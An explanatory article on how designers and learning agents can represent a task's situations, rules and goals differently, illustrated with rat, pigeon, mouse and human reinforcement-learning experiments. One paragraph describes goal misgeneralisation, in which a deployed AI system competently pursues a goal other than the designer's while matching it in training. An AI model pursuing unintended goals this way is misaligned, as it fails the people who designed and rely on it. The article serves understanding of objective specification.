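# When a task's designer and the agent represent the task differently, and what follows for specifying objectives

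## What does it mean for a designer and an agent to represent the same task differently?

Reinforcement learning is the study of how an agent learns by trial and error to act in ways that bring reward. Psychologists and neuroscientists use it to model learning in animals and people. Engineers use it to train programs that play chess, control robots or solve mathematics problems. In each case, a task designer, such as an experimenter or an engineer, decides which situations can come up, what follows from each action and what earns a reward. The agent is whatever performs the task and learns from it, such as a rat, a student volunteer or a piece of software.

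The designer knows how the task works because they wrote it, but the agent has to infer from experience what the situations are, which rules connect them and what is worth having. Its answers can differ a lot from the designer's and still earn it almost as much reward, so the difference may not show in the score.

### The basic terms

An observation is what the agent receives from its surroundings at one moment, such as the sight of a lamp or the pixels of a video frame. An action is what the agent does next. In *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) call a sequence of actions and observations an experience. In their example, a rat in a maze turns left or right at a junction and then runs into a wall or smells a pellet nearby.

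An agent can't learn anything if it treats every moment as unique. Its state representation is its internal summary of its situation, and this determines which moments it treats as the same. Two people on the same busy street can need summaries that barely overlap. Someone who wants to cross needs to know where the crossing is and what the pedestrian signal shows, while someone who wants a taxi, as Amir and colleagues point out, needs to know what type of vehicle is coming and whether it is free.

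A good summary helps largely by grouping things together. Song, Takahashi and colleagues (2022), in *Minimal cross-trial generalization in learning the representation of an odor-guided choice task*, imagine two campus cafeterias with the same menu because one caterer runs both. A student who has noticed this can store the two as one state. If the student then hears that cafeteria A has a favourite dish today, or eats a good salad there, the student learns about cafeteria B as well.

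A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. "Always press the left lever" is a policy, and so is "press left seven times in ten, whichever lamps are lit". The reward signal is the number or outcome that the designer delivers to shape the policy. For a chess program, it can be 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw.

A goal, by contrast, belongs to the agent. It is a preference ordering over possible courses of experience, so given any two, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent. A hungry rat prefers routes through the maze that are likely to end at food. When the same rat is thirsty, it ranks those routes by their chances of reaching water. Standard reinforcement learning assumes that any goal amounts to collecting as much reward as possible over time, which is known as the reward hypothesis. Even if that were true, it would imply only that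 *some* reward signal matches the rat's goal, and the experimenter may have picked a different one.

### Situations, rules and wants

With these terms in hand, it is possible to say where a designer and an agent can part ways.

A designer and an agent may distinguish different situations. In chess, for example, the designer usually writes the state representation by hand. It lists where the pieces stand, whose turn it is, and whether the king or a rook has already moved, which affects whether castling is legal. If the designer omits that last item, the program can represent two positions with different legal moves as the same state, even though the designer distinguishes them.

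They may also believe different rules. The generative task structure is the set of rules by which the designer actually produces cues, outcomes and rewards, and an agent can get those rules wrong. Dezfouli and Balleine (2019), in *Learning the structure of the world*, gave rats a task with several stages between the start and the goal. The rats had no way to know beforehand how many stages there were or which cues marked them. Early in training they chose as if the task had no sequence at all and each outcome came straight from the latest action. (Dezfouli and Balleine treat this as a matter of how the rats represent states and actions, and the border is indeed soft. A rat that doesn't believe in a sequence has little reason to keep track of its place in one.)

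Finally, the designer and the agent may want different things. This difference is the hardest to see, because an agent can agree with the designer about every situation and rule and still pursue a different goal.

### A lamp and two levers

In an invented example, a box has a left lever and a right lever, with a lamp above each. One lamp is red and the other is white. Pressing the lever under the red lamp delivers a food pellet, and pressing the other lever delivers nothing. Out of habit or oversight, the designer leaves the red lamp on the left throughout training.

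During training, the red lamp is always above the left lever. One rat learns to press under the red lamp, and another learns to press on the left. Both earn the pellet on 100% of trials, and their records of presses are identical. When the designer swaps the lamps, the rat that follows colour moves to the right lever and still earns 100%, while the rat that follows side stays on the left and earns 0%. If the designer places the red lamp by coin toss before every trial, the rat that follows side earns 50% on average.

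Let *q* be the share of trials on which the red lamp is on the left. The colour-follower earns 1 per trial and the side-follower earns *q* on average, so the gap between them is 1 − *q*. In training *q* is 1, so the gap is zero and would still be zero after ten thousand more training trials. An imperfect overlap can also hide the difference. If the red lamp is on the left in 95 trials out of 100, the side-follower is correct 95% of the time. It would pass a criterion of 90% correct and look like a rat that had learned to follow the colour but had occasional lapses of attention.

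The swap doesn't show what the side-follower has got wrong. Colour may never enter its state representation, so that all trials look alike, or it may tell red from white but believe that colour has nothing to do with food. Either rat would press left every time. Their behaviour would probably differ only during relearning, when a rat that already distinguishes the colours should learn faster because it has less to learn. The colour-follower may be responding to brightness rather than colour, since real rats see red light poorly and a rat that pressed under the dimmer lamp would also pass the swap.

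For a third rat, the rewarded lever clicks as it releases the pellet, while the other lever is silent. This rat distinguishes the colours and knows that pressing under red brings a click and a pellet, so it has the situations and the rules right. But it presses because it likes the click. Psychologists call the pellet an extrinsic reward, meaning one that the designer defines and delivers. The click has intrinsic reward, which is value the rat itself assigns to it.

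Rearranging the lamps cannot reveal that this rat is after the click, because the lever under the red lamp always produces both the click and the pellet. The designer has to separate the two, for instance by rewiring the box so that the lever under the red lamp still delivers the pellet but the lever under the white lamp makes the click. A hungry rat that follows the colour will keep pressing the lever under the red lamp, while the rat that likes the click will soon switch to the other lever and stop earning pellets.

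| Share of trials that earn a pellet | Red lamp always left (training) | Red lamp always right | Red lamp placed at random | Random placement, click moved to the white lamp's lever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rat that follows colour | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Rat that follows side | 100% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Rat that wants the click | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

(The side-follower's figures hold until it starts to relearn, and the click-lover's 0% holds once it has located the click.)

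The first column is the same for all three rats. Two policies that choose the same action in every situation that training contains will earn the same reward in training. So equal reward in training does not show that two agents share a representation or a goal, or that either agent shares the designer's. To learn more, somebody has to change the task in a way that makes the candidates behave differently, which requires having thought of those candidates. For example, a designer who never considers that a rat might care about a click will not rewire the click.

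Arguably, the side-follower hasn't made a mistake. While the red lamp stays on the left, colour doesn't affect the outcome of any press, so the rat has the same reason to merge red and white as the student has to merge the two cafeterias. Its representation is smaller than the designer's and works just as well. Amir and colleagues would go further. They hold that for living agents there is typically no true state representation to approximate, because the distinctions that matter depend on the agent's current goal. In the theory they build on this idea, states are "telic", meaning that each state is a class of experience distributions that are equally good for a given goal.

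This seems right about distinctions but less so about rules. The box's wiring determines which presses bring food, and a rat that believes a left press brings food wherever the red lamp hangs is wrong about that, even on days when the belief does it no harm.

### Animals that passed the same test differently

Real laboratory animals also split up in this way, though less neatly than invented ones. Castro, Albrecht-Buehler and Wasserman (2026), in *Focused and distributed*, trained six pigeons to sort images into two categories by pecking one of two buttons, and rewarded correct choices with food. Each image was a ring of five coloured circles. One circle predicted the category perfectly. On any given image, three of the other four matched the correct category and one matched the wrong one, so a bird could also do very well by judging the general look of the ring.

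All six birds reached 90% correct on both categories, the fastest in 5 days and the slowest in 36. The researchers then mixed in images in which the perfect predictor pointed to one category and most of the other circles pointed to the other. They gave food for either answer on these trials so that the test would not teach the birds which to choose. One pigeon followed the perfect predictor on 94% of the conflicting images. Another did so on 53%, close to chance, and the slowest learner on only 36%, so it usually chose the category that most of the other circles pointed to. The touchscreen recorded no pecks by that bird at the perfect predictor while it inspected the images.

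The average over the six was 76%. Someone who saw only that figure would conclude that pigeons mostly rely on the best cue, which is true of some of these birds but not of the slowest learner. None of the birds was doing the task wrong, since the images allowed both solutions. But birds with the same score now could score differently if the cues changed, depending on what they had learned to look at. Castro and colleagues predict that swapping the weak cues and the strong cue would be hardest for the birds with the narrowest focus, and that birds with a wider spread of attention would be quicker to pick up a strong new cue. They have not yet tested these predictions.

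This worry is an old one in animal research. *Invariant visual object recognition and shape processing in rats* (Zoccolan, 2015) describes experiments, published in the 1930s, in which Karl Lashley trained rats to jump at one of two cards. The correct card fell back and let the rat reach food, while the wrong one stayed put and the rat dropped into a net. Rats learned to tell a triangle from a circle or a cross, and often still could when Lashley changed the size of the shapes. But when he covered parts of the figures, he found that most of the rats were responding to only part of the figure, usually its lower or inner edge. Lashley labelled the correct card "triangle", but many of the rats were responding to something closer to "that bottom edge".

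What the rats learned about the correct card also seems to have depended on which incorrect card the experimenter paired with it. Isadore Krechevsky, working with the same apparatus, trained some rats to tell rows of small squares from columns of the same number of squares. When these rats were offered a new card with continuous stripes in the orientation they had learned, they preferred it even to the card that had earned them food. Other rats learned to tell the rows or columns from an X made of fewer squares. They also learned to choose the correct card, but they showed no such preference for the stripes. Zoccolan's explanation is that the card with fewer squares differed in overall brightness, so these rats could choose correctly by comparing brightness and had no need to notice orientation.

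### What experimenters and engineers can get wrong

Amir and colleagues write that in any experiment, nothing guarantees that the subjects share the experimenter's representation of the task, or that their preferences match the ones the reward implies.

The danger for an experimenter is drawing a false conclusion from sound data. Suppose a researcher wants to know which part of the brain stores memories of colour. She trains rats in the box with the lamps, damages one brain area, finds that the rats still earn 100%, and concludes that colour memory doesn't depend on that area. But if the rats were side-followers, they never used colour, so her conclusion doesn't follow from their scores.

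Unlike an experimenter, an engineer can sometimes give the agent a state representation directly, as in a game like chess. But nobody can write out such a representation for a robot that has to learn flexible movements in an unfamiliar environment, so designers commonly let a deep neural network approximate one. Training then determines which distinctions the network keeps, and, as the lamps show, the reward may not depend on those distinctions. An experimenter swaps the lamps in a box as a deliberate test, whereas an engineer's system may first meet a comparable change when it is already in use. It may then pursue the wrong goal very competently, a failure known as goal misgeneralisation.

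There is some reason to expect more capable agents to converge on the designer's version of the task's rules. *General agents need world models*, by Richens, Everitt and Abel, proves that any agent able to generalise to multi-step goal-directed tasks must have learned a predictive model of its environment. The better the agent performs, or the more complex the goals it can achieve, the more accurate that model has to be. The paper also shows how to extract the model from the agent's policy, which should help a designer check what the agent believes. But two agents with the same accurate model of what will happen can still rank the outcomes differently. The rat that wants the click already predicts the box correctly, and a better model would help it find clicks.

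## Do trained animals distinguish the situations the experimenter had in mind?

*Minimal cross-trial generalization in learning the representation of an odor-guided choice task* reports a well-documented case of animals dividing up a task differently from its designer. Song and colleagues pooled the choices of 22 rats over 322 daily sessions from three earlier experiments that used the same task. Every rat had trained extensively on the task before the analysed sessions.

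### Three odours and two wells

A trial begins when a light comes on and the rat pokes its nose into a port. The port releases one of three odours, and the rat then has three seconds to enter a fluid well on the left or the right. One odour means that only the left well will give a reward, and another means that only the right well will. These are called "forced-choice" trials, but the rat can still choose the wrong well, and then the light goes off and it gets nothing. The third odour means that either well will give a reward, so the rat has a free choice. Out of every 20 trials, 7 are free-choice, and the other 13 are split about evenly between the two forced kinds.

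The reward at each well depends on the well's side and the current block of trials, never on the odour. A session has four blocks of about 70 trials. In the first, one well gives a drop of sugar water after half a second and the other gives the same drop after 1 to 7 seconds. In the second, the wells swap. In the third, one well gives two drops and the other gives one, and in the fourth they swap again. Nothing signals a change of block, so the rat has to work it out from the rewards.

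This design contains a shortcut. If the forced-left odour has just led to two drops from the left well, the left well will also give two drops on the next free choice. A rat that knew this could use all 13 forced trials in every 20 to guide its choices on the other 7.

### Four states or six

Song and colleagues wrote several learning models that differ in which situations they merge. A state in these models is the rat's situation after it chooses a well.

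The four-state model matches the task as designed. It has one state for rewarded left choices and one for rewarded right choices, whichever odour came first. The other two states cover the wrong choices on forced trials. The six-state model has a separate state for each combination of odour and well, so what the rat learns about the left well after one odour does not carry over to the other odours.

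Both models learn by the same rule. After each trial, the value of the state moves part of the way towards the reward that the rat just received:

new *V* = old *V* + *η* × (*γ*^*d* × *r* − old *V*)

Here *r* is the number of drops and *d* is the wait in seconds. The discount rate *γ* lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks a reward for every second of waiting, and the learning rate *η* sets how far the value moves. The models then favour the well with the higher value, with allowances for a preferred side, a habit of repeating the last choice and the occasional random lapse. (They take it for granted that a rat wants more sugar sooner, and leave out any other intrinsic reward it might find in the task.)

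Suppose a new block has just begun, and the left well now gives two drops instead of one, while the right well gives one instead of two. Let *γ* be 0.81, so that a drop after half a second is worth 0.9 and two drops are worth 1.8. The rat still values left at 0.9 and right at 1.8. It then smells the forced-left odour, goes left and gets two drops. With a learning rate of 0.25, about what Song and colleagues estimated, the value of left becomes 0.9 + 0.25 × (1.8 − 0.9) = 1.125.

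In the four-state model, the value of left is now 1.125 on free choices too. In the six-state model, it is still 0.9 on free choices, because forced trials don't change those values. After three rewarded forced trials on each side, the values in the four-state model are about 1.42 for left and 1.28 for right, so the rat would already prefer left on its first free choice of the new block. In the six-state model, the free-choice values would still be 0.9 for left and 1.8 for right, and the rat would probably go to the wrong well.

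Because a rat might generalise a little between forced and free-choice trials, Song and colleagues also built two hybrid models. The hybrid-value model takes a weighted average of the four-state and six-state values, with weight *w*₄ on the four-state values. If *w*₄ is 0.2, the single forced trial raises the free-choice value of left from 0.9 to 0.945. The hybrid-learning model keeps six states, but each rewarded forced trial also updates the matching free-choice state, and vice versa, at a separate generalisation rate. If that rate is 0.01, the same value rises from 0.9 to 0.909.

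### What the rats did

The rats were good at the task. They stayed accurate on forced trials throughout and shifted their free choices towards the better well in each block, so their average scores would not have made an experimenter suspicious.

Song and colleagues first ran a check that needed no learning model. They tested whether rats that had chosen the worse well on a free trial were more likely to choose correctly on the next free trial if they had more rewarded forced trials in between. They found no evidence that they were. In a logistic regression, the average effect was between −0.022 and 0.035 with 95% probability, and the range for every individual rat included zero. Even at the top of the group's range, each forced trial would multiply the odds of a correct free choice by only about 1.04, and rats had on average about two forced trials for every free one.

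They then compared the models by the Watanabe–Akaike information criterion (WAIC), which estimates how well a fitted model would predict new choices. It favours models that give high probability to the choices the animals made, and it penalises flexibility, since a very flexible model can fit noise. Lower scores are better, and the six-state model scored 1,211 lower than the four-state model, with a standard error of 78.

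That difference is small per trial, averaging about 0.013 over roughly 90,000 trials. A small average is unsurprising because the two models should match on most trials and differ mainly on free choices soon after a block change. But the total difference is more than 15 standard errors from zero, so noise is a poor explanation for it.

The hybrids did only slightly better than the six-state model, by 134 and 53 points. The average weight on the four-state values was between 0.05 and 0.28. The generalisation rate was between 0 and 0.01, while the ordinary learning rate was between 0.22 and 0.28.

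The four-state model fitted one rat better than the six-state model did, and a few others partly generalised. The two hybrid models largely identified the same rats (correlation 0.82), so the differences between rats are probably not an artefact of one model. Rats relied on the shared representation slightly more in the second half of their sessions, but a small subset of them accounts for the increase. Practice doesn't obviously explain it, because the rats that changed most had done very few sessions.

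### Why the mismatch lasted

Most of the rats didn't find the shortcut, despite having every opportunity, partly because it was hardly worth finding. When Song and colleagues switched a simulated average rat from the six-state to the four-state representation, it adapted much faster after each block change but earned only about 0.05 more drops per trial, or roughly 5%. Over a session of 280 trials, that adds up to 14 drops, less than a millilitre of sugar water.

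The gain is so small because of the task's design. The representation matters mainly on free choices shortly after a change, since a six-state rat soon learns about the new block from the free choices themselves. In the first two blocks, a wrong free choice doesn't reduce the amount of sugar the rat gets, because both wells give one drop and the worse one just gives it later.

The rats with more weight on the four-state values earned more on average (a correlation of 0.64), so the shortcut seems to have helped them. But the rats that came to rely on it more in later sessions earned no more in those sessions, and the correlation may partly reflect some other difference between the rats.

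Song and colleagues offer other explanations too, one of which is that using four states may take the animal more effort than using six. The six-state representation needs only two facts, which odour came and which well the rat entered. To use four states, the rat must also represent how the two combine, because the right well gives a reward after the free-choice odour but not after the forced-left odour. If sorting trials in this way is laborious, giving up a 5% gain to avoid it could be quite sensible.

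Another explanation is that odour dominates other cues for rats. They learn odours quickly and remember them very well, so they may group their experiences by smell even when location would be more useful.

The third possibility is that a rat might not store values for the wells, but directly adjust its policy, its tendency to go left or right after each odour. On a forced-left trial there is no reward for going right, so the rat already goes left almost every time, and an extra drop can barely strengthen that tendency. Such a rat would look like a six-state rat because it also learns separately for each odour. The data are therefore better evidence that forced trials didn't inform free choices than that rats keep six separate values.

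The difference matters to anyone who uses the task to study the brain, and the rats in all three experiments carried electrodes for that purpose. A researcher who assumed the designer's representation would look for the wrong signal in dopamine neurons, which respond to prediction error, the gap between the reward the animal gets and the reward it expected. In the example above, if the rat goes left on the first free choice after the single forced-left trial and gets two drops, the prediction error is 0.675 under the four-state model and 0.9 under the six-state model.

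An animal may distinguish fewer situations than the experimenter had in mind, or more. In *Uncovering the ‘state’*, Langdon, Song and Niv describe a task in which a green light means that pressing a lever will be rewarded, and a red light means that leaving it alone will be. An animal that remembers only that some light came on will find the task more random than it is. An animal that also tracks the room's temperature and the weather may learn the task correctly, but much more slowly. Most of Song's rats resemble the second animal, since they kept a distinction that didn't affect what they received from a rewarded well.

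### Animals that do merge situations

Rats can group situations by what they lead to, which psychologists call acquired equivalence. *Acquired equivalence and distinctiveness of cues* (Honey and Hall, 1989) gave an early account of it. *Acquired equivalence and distinctiveness of cues using a sensory preconditioning procedure* (Honey and Hall, 1991) describes a later experiment in which rats received two flavours, each mixed with a companion flavour. Some rats got the same companion both times, and others got different ones. The researchers then made the rats averse to the first flavour. The aversion spread more strongly to the second flavour when the two had shared a companion.

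*Diminished acquired equivalence yet good discrimination performance in older participants* (Robinson and Owens, 2013) describes an experiment by Honey and Ward-Robinson that is a closer parallel to the odour task. Rats spent time in four differently decorated boxes. In boxes A and C, a tone signalled food and a clicker signalled no food. In boxes B and D, the signals were reversed. The rats approached the food site at the right times, which showed that they had learned all eight combinations of box and sound.

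The experimenters then reversed all eight combinations for one group of rats and only four for another. The rats with the complete reversal recovered faster. If the rats had memorised eight separate facts, the partial reversal should have been no harder, since it left only half as much to relearn. Robinson and Owens explain that A and C are still alike after a complete reversal, so what a rat learns in one box is also true in the other. The partial reversal breaks up the pairs, so a rat that has come to treat A and C as the same kind of place will wrongly apply what it learns in one to the other.

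These rats merged boxes, while Song's rats kept their odours apart. Song and colleagues suggest that having to choose a correct action may hinder merging. Food arrived in Honey and Ward-Robinson's boxes whatever the rat did, whereas two odours in the choice task had the same outcome only if the rat chose a rewarded well.

*Macphail (1987) Revisited* describes pigeons that had to choose a circle after seeing either a red light or a vertical line. The birds then learned to choose a blue light after the red one. Without further training, they also tended to choose blue after the vertical line, although they had never seen the two together. They treated the red light and the vertical line as equivalent even though they had to choose correctly to be rewarded. The need to choose therefore doesn't prevent all animals from forming equivalences, though rats may differ from pigeons.

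Rats' reliance on the identity of particular odours doesn't seem to be fixed either. In *Persistent representation of a prior schema in the orbitofrontal cortex facilitates learning*, rats could earn a reward only when an odour differed from the one on the previous trial. At first they responded on every trial, and they needed 9 or 10 sessions to learn the rule. When the experimenters introduced eight new odours under the same rule, the rats reached 80% correct within a single session. They couldn't have solved the task by giving each odour a fixed value, since any odour could be right on one trial and wrong on another. They had to compare each odour with the previous one and otherwise ignore its identity.

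Weak pressure from reward can't fully explain Song's result, because rats also find shared structure when it earns them nothing extra. Honey and Ward-Robinson's rats got their food whether or not they merged the boxes. In the task with the non-matching odours, the rats at first responded on every trial and so already collected every reward. Learning the rule mainly spared them useless responses. A gain of 5% may still have been too small to overcome whatever kept Song's rats from merging their odours. The comparison is also loose, because applying a rule to new odours differs from transferring a well's value from one familiar odour to another. A tighter test would keep Song's task but make merging more rewarding, for example by changing the blocks more often. If pressure from reward plays a part, more rats should then move towards four states.

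Transfer doesn't prove that an animal has merged two situations into one. *Mediated configural learning in rats* gives two explanations for the flavour result, and both predict that the rat will refuse the second flavour. The rat may have stored the two flavours and their companion as a single compound. Or it may have kept them separate, but the first flavour reminded it of the companion while it was falling ill, so the companion became unpleasant too. The second flavour would then put the rat off by bringing the companion to mind.

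Animals can also split a situation that the experimenter regards as one. Once an animal has learned that a cue predicts a shock, experimenters usually try to remove the fear by presenting the cue with no shocks at all, but the fear often comes back. It comes back less if the shocks tail off gradually, even though the animal then receives more of them. Langdon and colleagues suggest that after an abrupt stop, the animal treats the new phase as a separate, safe state, even though the cue is the same, and still associates the old state with danger. On their account, a gradual change gives the animal no reason to infer a new state, so it unlearns the original fear.

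### Knowledge that performance hides

In Song's task, good scores hid a representation less economical than the designer's. Conversely, an animal can learn the designer's distinction without its scores showing it.

Kuchibhotla, Hindmarsh Sten and colleagues (2019), in *Dissociating task acquisition from expression during learning reveals latent knowledge*, trained mice to lick a tube for water after a target tone and to hold back after a different tone, the foil. On some days the researchers removed the tube for 20 to 40 trials in the middle of training while still playing the tones. Between trials 1,500 and 2,000, with the tube in place, 14 mice licked after 96% of the targets and 82% of the foils, as if they could barely tell the tones apart. With the tube gone, the same mice licked after 93% of the targets and only 19% of the foils. Most of the mistakes returned when the researchers put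 the tube back.

Seven of the mice were given these probe trials throughout training. Measured by the probe trials, they reached expert performance after about 1,765 trials, compared with 4,728 when measured with water available.

To test whether the thirsty mice were just tempted by the water tube in front of them, the researchers trained other mice to press a lever and brought out the tube only to deliver earned water. Presses after the foil still fell from 80% to about 38% when no water was available. Freely moving rats with a food cup always in front of them showed the same pattern, as did two ferrets.

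In an older fear experiment that Kuchibhotla and colleagues reanalysed, rats pressed a lever for sugar while a tone warned of a shock, unless a light had come before it. On trials without shocks, the rats pressed more than before when the light preceded the tone, and about as much as before when the tone came alone. Removing the outcome therefore doesn't simply make animals respond less.

*Removal of reinforcement improves instrumental performance in humans* found the same improvement in human volunteers, but attributes it to a weaker general urge to act rather than to the expression of previously hidden learning. In the mice, however, a change in readiness to lick doesn't fit the results well. Under the usual assumptions of signal detection theory, which separates how well someone tells two signals apart from how readily they respond, a shift large enough to cut licks after the foil from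 82% to 19% should also have cut licks after the target from 96% to roughly 48%, but they fell only to 93%.

However, the human volunteers also improved on the standard measure of sensitivity, and the study still attributed this to a bias towards action, so that measure can't settle the matter by itself. Kuchibhotla and colleagues also argue that a model with a shifted threshold fitted their animals' behaviour less well than one that changed only the strength of the signal to hold back. In that second model, the learned values are the same with and without water. Both sides nevertheless agree that a score on rewarded trials mixes what the subject has learned with how eager it is to respond.

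Probe trials are also an imperfect test of what an animal has learned, because animals react to the absence of a reward. *Slow or sudden*, a review of learning curves, cites the finding that rats trained to run down a double runway for water ran faster when the experimenter withheld an expected reward.

With water available, the mice needed between 2,187 and 8,838 trials to become experts. On probe trials, the range was only 1,348 to 2,332. An experimenter who saw just the first range would conclude that the fastest mouse learned four times as fast as the slowest. But if the probe trials measure knowledge roughly correctly, most of that gap seems to come from how soon each mouse began to act on what it knew. The differences among Song's rats are of another kind, since in the models they come from the representation itself.

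It is less clear why the mice licked after the foil. Drieu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) have since studied the hidden learning in the sensory cortex, in *Rapid emergence of latent knowledge in the sensory cortex drives learning*. One interpretation, from their university, Johns Hopkins (2025), is that animals that appear to make mistakes are sometimes testing the limits of what they know. Kuchibhotla and colleagues had also considered impulsiveness, and their mice did respond faster when water was available. They also calculated that licking after every tone brought in the most water early in training. If that explains the licking, the mice had little reason to show that they could tell the tones apart, much as Song's rats had little reason to merge their odours.

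Song's rats always chose with sugar on offer, so some of them could have known more about the wells than their choices showed. An experimenter could test this by offering a free choice without sugar soon after a block change, when the rat has had only forced trials to learn from. There is less reason to expect hidden knowledge in the rats than there was in the mice, because a general urge to act would push a rat towards both wells equally.

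## Do people who are given instructions form the model of the task that was intended?

A rat has to work out a task's rules from what happens to it, but an experimenter can explain them to a person. Instructions should therefore make it much easier for the person to understand the task as the experimenter intended. Researchers studying the two-stage task, which Daw and colleagues introduced in 2011, now disagree about how much instructions help.

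### The two-stage task

Each trial has two choices. In the original design, as *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* describes it, the person first picks option A or B. Option A usually leads to a blue screen and B to a pink one. These common transitions can occur on 70% of trials, with rare transitions to the other screen on the remaining 30%. Each screen offers two further options, each with its own chance of paying out. These chances drift slowly whatever the person does (*Gaze data reveal distinct choice processes underlying model-based and model-free reinforcement learning*, which uses this design), so there is always something left to learn.

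Psychologists use the task to tell apart two ways of learning. Model-free learning strengthens an action when reward follows it and weakens it when none does, without representing how the action led to the reward. Model-based learning uses a model of the task, such as "A usually leads to blue and B usually leads to pink", to work out the value of each first choice from what it is likely to lead to. Researchers associate model-free learning with habits and model-based learning with planning.

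Suppose someone chooses A, a rare transition takes them to the pink screen, and the option they pick there pays out. A model-free learner chooses A again, because money followed A. A model-based learner switches to B, because the pink screen now looks better and B is the usual way to get there.

Suppose both screens start with a value of 0.5 and the payment raises the pink screen's value to 0.75. For the model-based learner, A is now worth 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575, and B is worth 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.675. The model-free learner raises the value of A itself, from 0.5 to 0.75 if it learns at the same rate, and leaves B at 0.5.

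If the pink option doesn't pay, the predictions swap: the model-free learner turns away from A and the model-based learner stays with it. After a common transition, both would repeat a choice that paid and drop one that didn't. Researchers therefore compare how often people repeat their first choice after each combination of transition and outcome. They take a tendency to repeat after a payment, whatever the transition, as a sign of model-free learning. They take it as a sign of model-based learning if payment encourages repetition after common transitions and discourages it after rare ones. They can also fit a hybrid model that mixes the two sets of values, with a weight from 0 for purely model-free choices to 1 for purely model-based ones.

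Earlier studies nearly always found that healthy adults used a mixture of model-based and model-free control. Researchers now treat this result as a fact about the person. For example, *Dissecting the interplay of model-based control, impulsivity and compulsivity on self-control* relates people's model-based control in the task to their self-control in daily life. This interpretation assumes that the participants all used the right model of the task.

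### Magic carpets and spaceships

In *Humans are primarily model-based and not model-free learners in the two-stage task* (preprint 2019, journal article 2020), Feher da Silva and Hare argue that many participants did not form the intended model of the task. They explain in an informal account of the work, *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*, that they had set out to study habits but found that reward sometimes had a negative effect on participants' choices, which neither model-based nor model-free learning could explain. They concluded that people had misunderstood the task, so they rewrote the instructions as a story.

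In one version, the participant is a musician who chooses between two magic carpets. Each carpet normally flies to its own mountain, where genies in lamps may pay for a song, but strong winds sometimes force it to land on the other mountain. Another version uses spaceships. The stories keep the probabilities of the original task but give the rare transitions a cause. Feher da Silva and Hare expected the stories to reduce confusion, but they were surprised that the signs of model-free learning almost disappeared.

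Only 45 people received the stories, 21 in one version and 24 in the other. *Model-free or muddled models in the two-stage task?* (Feher da Silva and Hare, 2018), a poster with early results, compared these participants' model-based weights with those from two earlier experiments.

| Experiment | Median model-based weight | Middle half of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Original task, 17 people | 0.39 | 0.29 to 0.59 |
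| Later repetition, 206 people | 0.27 | 0.00 to 0.66 |
| Magic carpet | 0.76 | 0.56 to 0.84 |
| Spaceship | 0.79 | 0.51 to 0.85 |

The later repetition comes from *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, which also wrapped the task in a cover story. So a story alone is probably not enough, and giving reasons for the rare transitions may matter more. But the comparison isn't a clean test of the instructions, because the earlier study recruited its participants online and gave them only 125 trials, and people weren't randomly assigned to the old or new instructions.

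The medians are also some way below 1, which, taken at face value, would still allow for some model-free learning. Feher da Silva and Hare respond that the weight can be misleading even for someone who only plans.

### How a planner can look like a creature of habit

To show this, they simulated purely model-based agents with mistaken ideas about the task. One kind learned from outcomes at a rate of 0.8 after common transitions and 0.2 after rare ones. A person might behave like this if they thought of a rare transition as a fluke from which they could learn little about the screen it leads to.

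The table shows the effect in an example where both screens again start at 0.5 and the agent has just chosen A. It gives the value of A minus the value of B on the next trial, so a positive number favours repeating A. The model-free agent and the agent with the correct model both have a learning rate of 0.5.

| What followed the choice of A | Model-free | Model-based, correct model | Model-based, discounts rare transitions |
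|---|---|---|---|
| Common transition, payment | +0.25 | +0.10 | +0.16 |
| Rare transition, payment | +0.25 | −0.10 | −0.04 |
| Common transition, no payment | −0.25 | −0.10 | −0.16 |
| Rare transition, no payment | −0.25 | +0.10 | +0.04 |

With the correct model, the two rows with a payment cancel out, so payment has no overall effect on repetition. In the last column, the two rows with a payment average +0.06 and the two without average −0.06. A mixture that added a small model-free effect of 0.06 to the model-based effect of 0.10 would produce the same result, although this agent has no model-free component.

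Another simulated agent believed that one first-stage symbol was unlucky and halved the value of whatever followed it. If B is the unlucky symbol, the agent's preference for A over B is 0.55 times the value of the blue screen minus 0.05 times the value of the pink one. A payment on the blue screen therefore makes A much more attractive, but a payment on the pink screen makes it only slightly less so. Since the agent mostly chooses A, it seems to repeat whichever choice paid. The standard analyses classed both agents as hybrids.

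These simulations show only that a wrong model could produce the usual result, so Feher da Silva and Hare looked for signs of misunderstanding in people's choices. In the spaceship version, different first-stage images could have the same meaning. If payment worked through habit, by strengthening the link between an image and a response, its effect should have been weaker when the next trial used a different image. The remaining effect of payment was about as strong with different images, which fits a mistaken belief about the task better than a habit. The best-fitting hybrid model also failed to reproduce how participants' choices depended on the four previous trials.

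None of this identifies what each participant believed. People can misunderstand a task in many ways, and an account of their misunderstanding that could fit any pattern of choices would explain very little.

### Learning the structure without being told

In *Explicit knowledge of task structure is a primary determinant of human model-based action*, Castro-Rodrigues, Akam and their colleagues (2022) let people learn a task from experience before explaining how it worked.

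The researchers simplified the task so that it needed little introduction. Participants saw four circles on a screen and used the arrow keys to choose the upper or lower one. A circle on the left or right then lit up, and pressing its key sometimes earned a coin. Each first choice led to one particular side 80% of the time. In most blocks of trials, one side paid out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the better side changed from time to time. Nobody told the participants any of this. They did four sessions of 300 trials in a single day.

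In all, 204 people took part, including 46 with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) and 49 with mood or anxiety disorders. The main analysis covers 67 healthy volunteers whose transition probabilities stayed fixed. In their first session, being paid made them much more likely to repeat a choice, but they showed no clear sign of taking the transition into account. By the third session, after up to 900 trials, a statistical test detected model-based learning in only 10 of the 67.

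The researchers then explained the structure to 41 of the 57 volunteers who had not passed that test. In the fourth session, 21 of these 41 passed it, compared with 1 of the 16 who received no explanation. Explaining the rules therefore helped far more than another 300 trials of practice. *No substantial change in the balance between model-free and model-based control* likewise reports that training on the task did little to change that balance.

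Even so, nearly half of the people who heard the explanation didn't pass. Some may have used the model too weakly for the test to detect it, while others may not have understood it or bothered to use it. The results also only partly support the idea that instructions remove model-free learning. Its estimated influence fell after the explanation, but unlike the increase in model-based learning, this fall was not reliably different from the change in the group that heard no explanation.

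People with OCD had gained less from experience alone than healthy volunteers had, but the same explanation helped both groups about equally. A clinician who tested the people with OCD only before the explanation might have concluded that they couldn't plan in this way.

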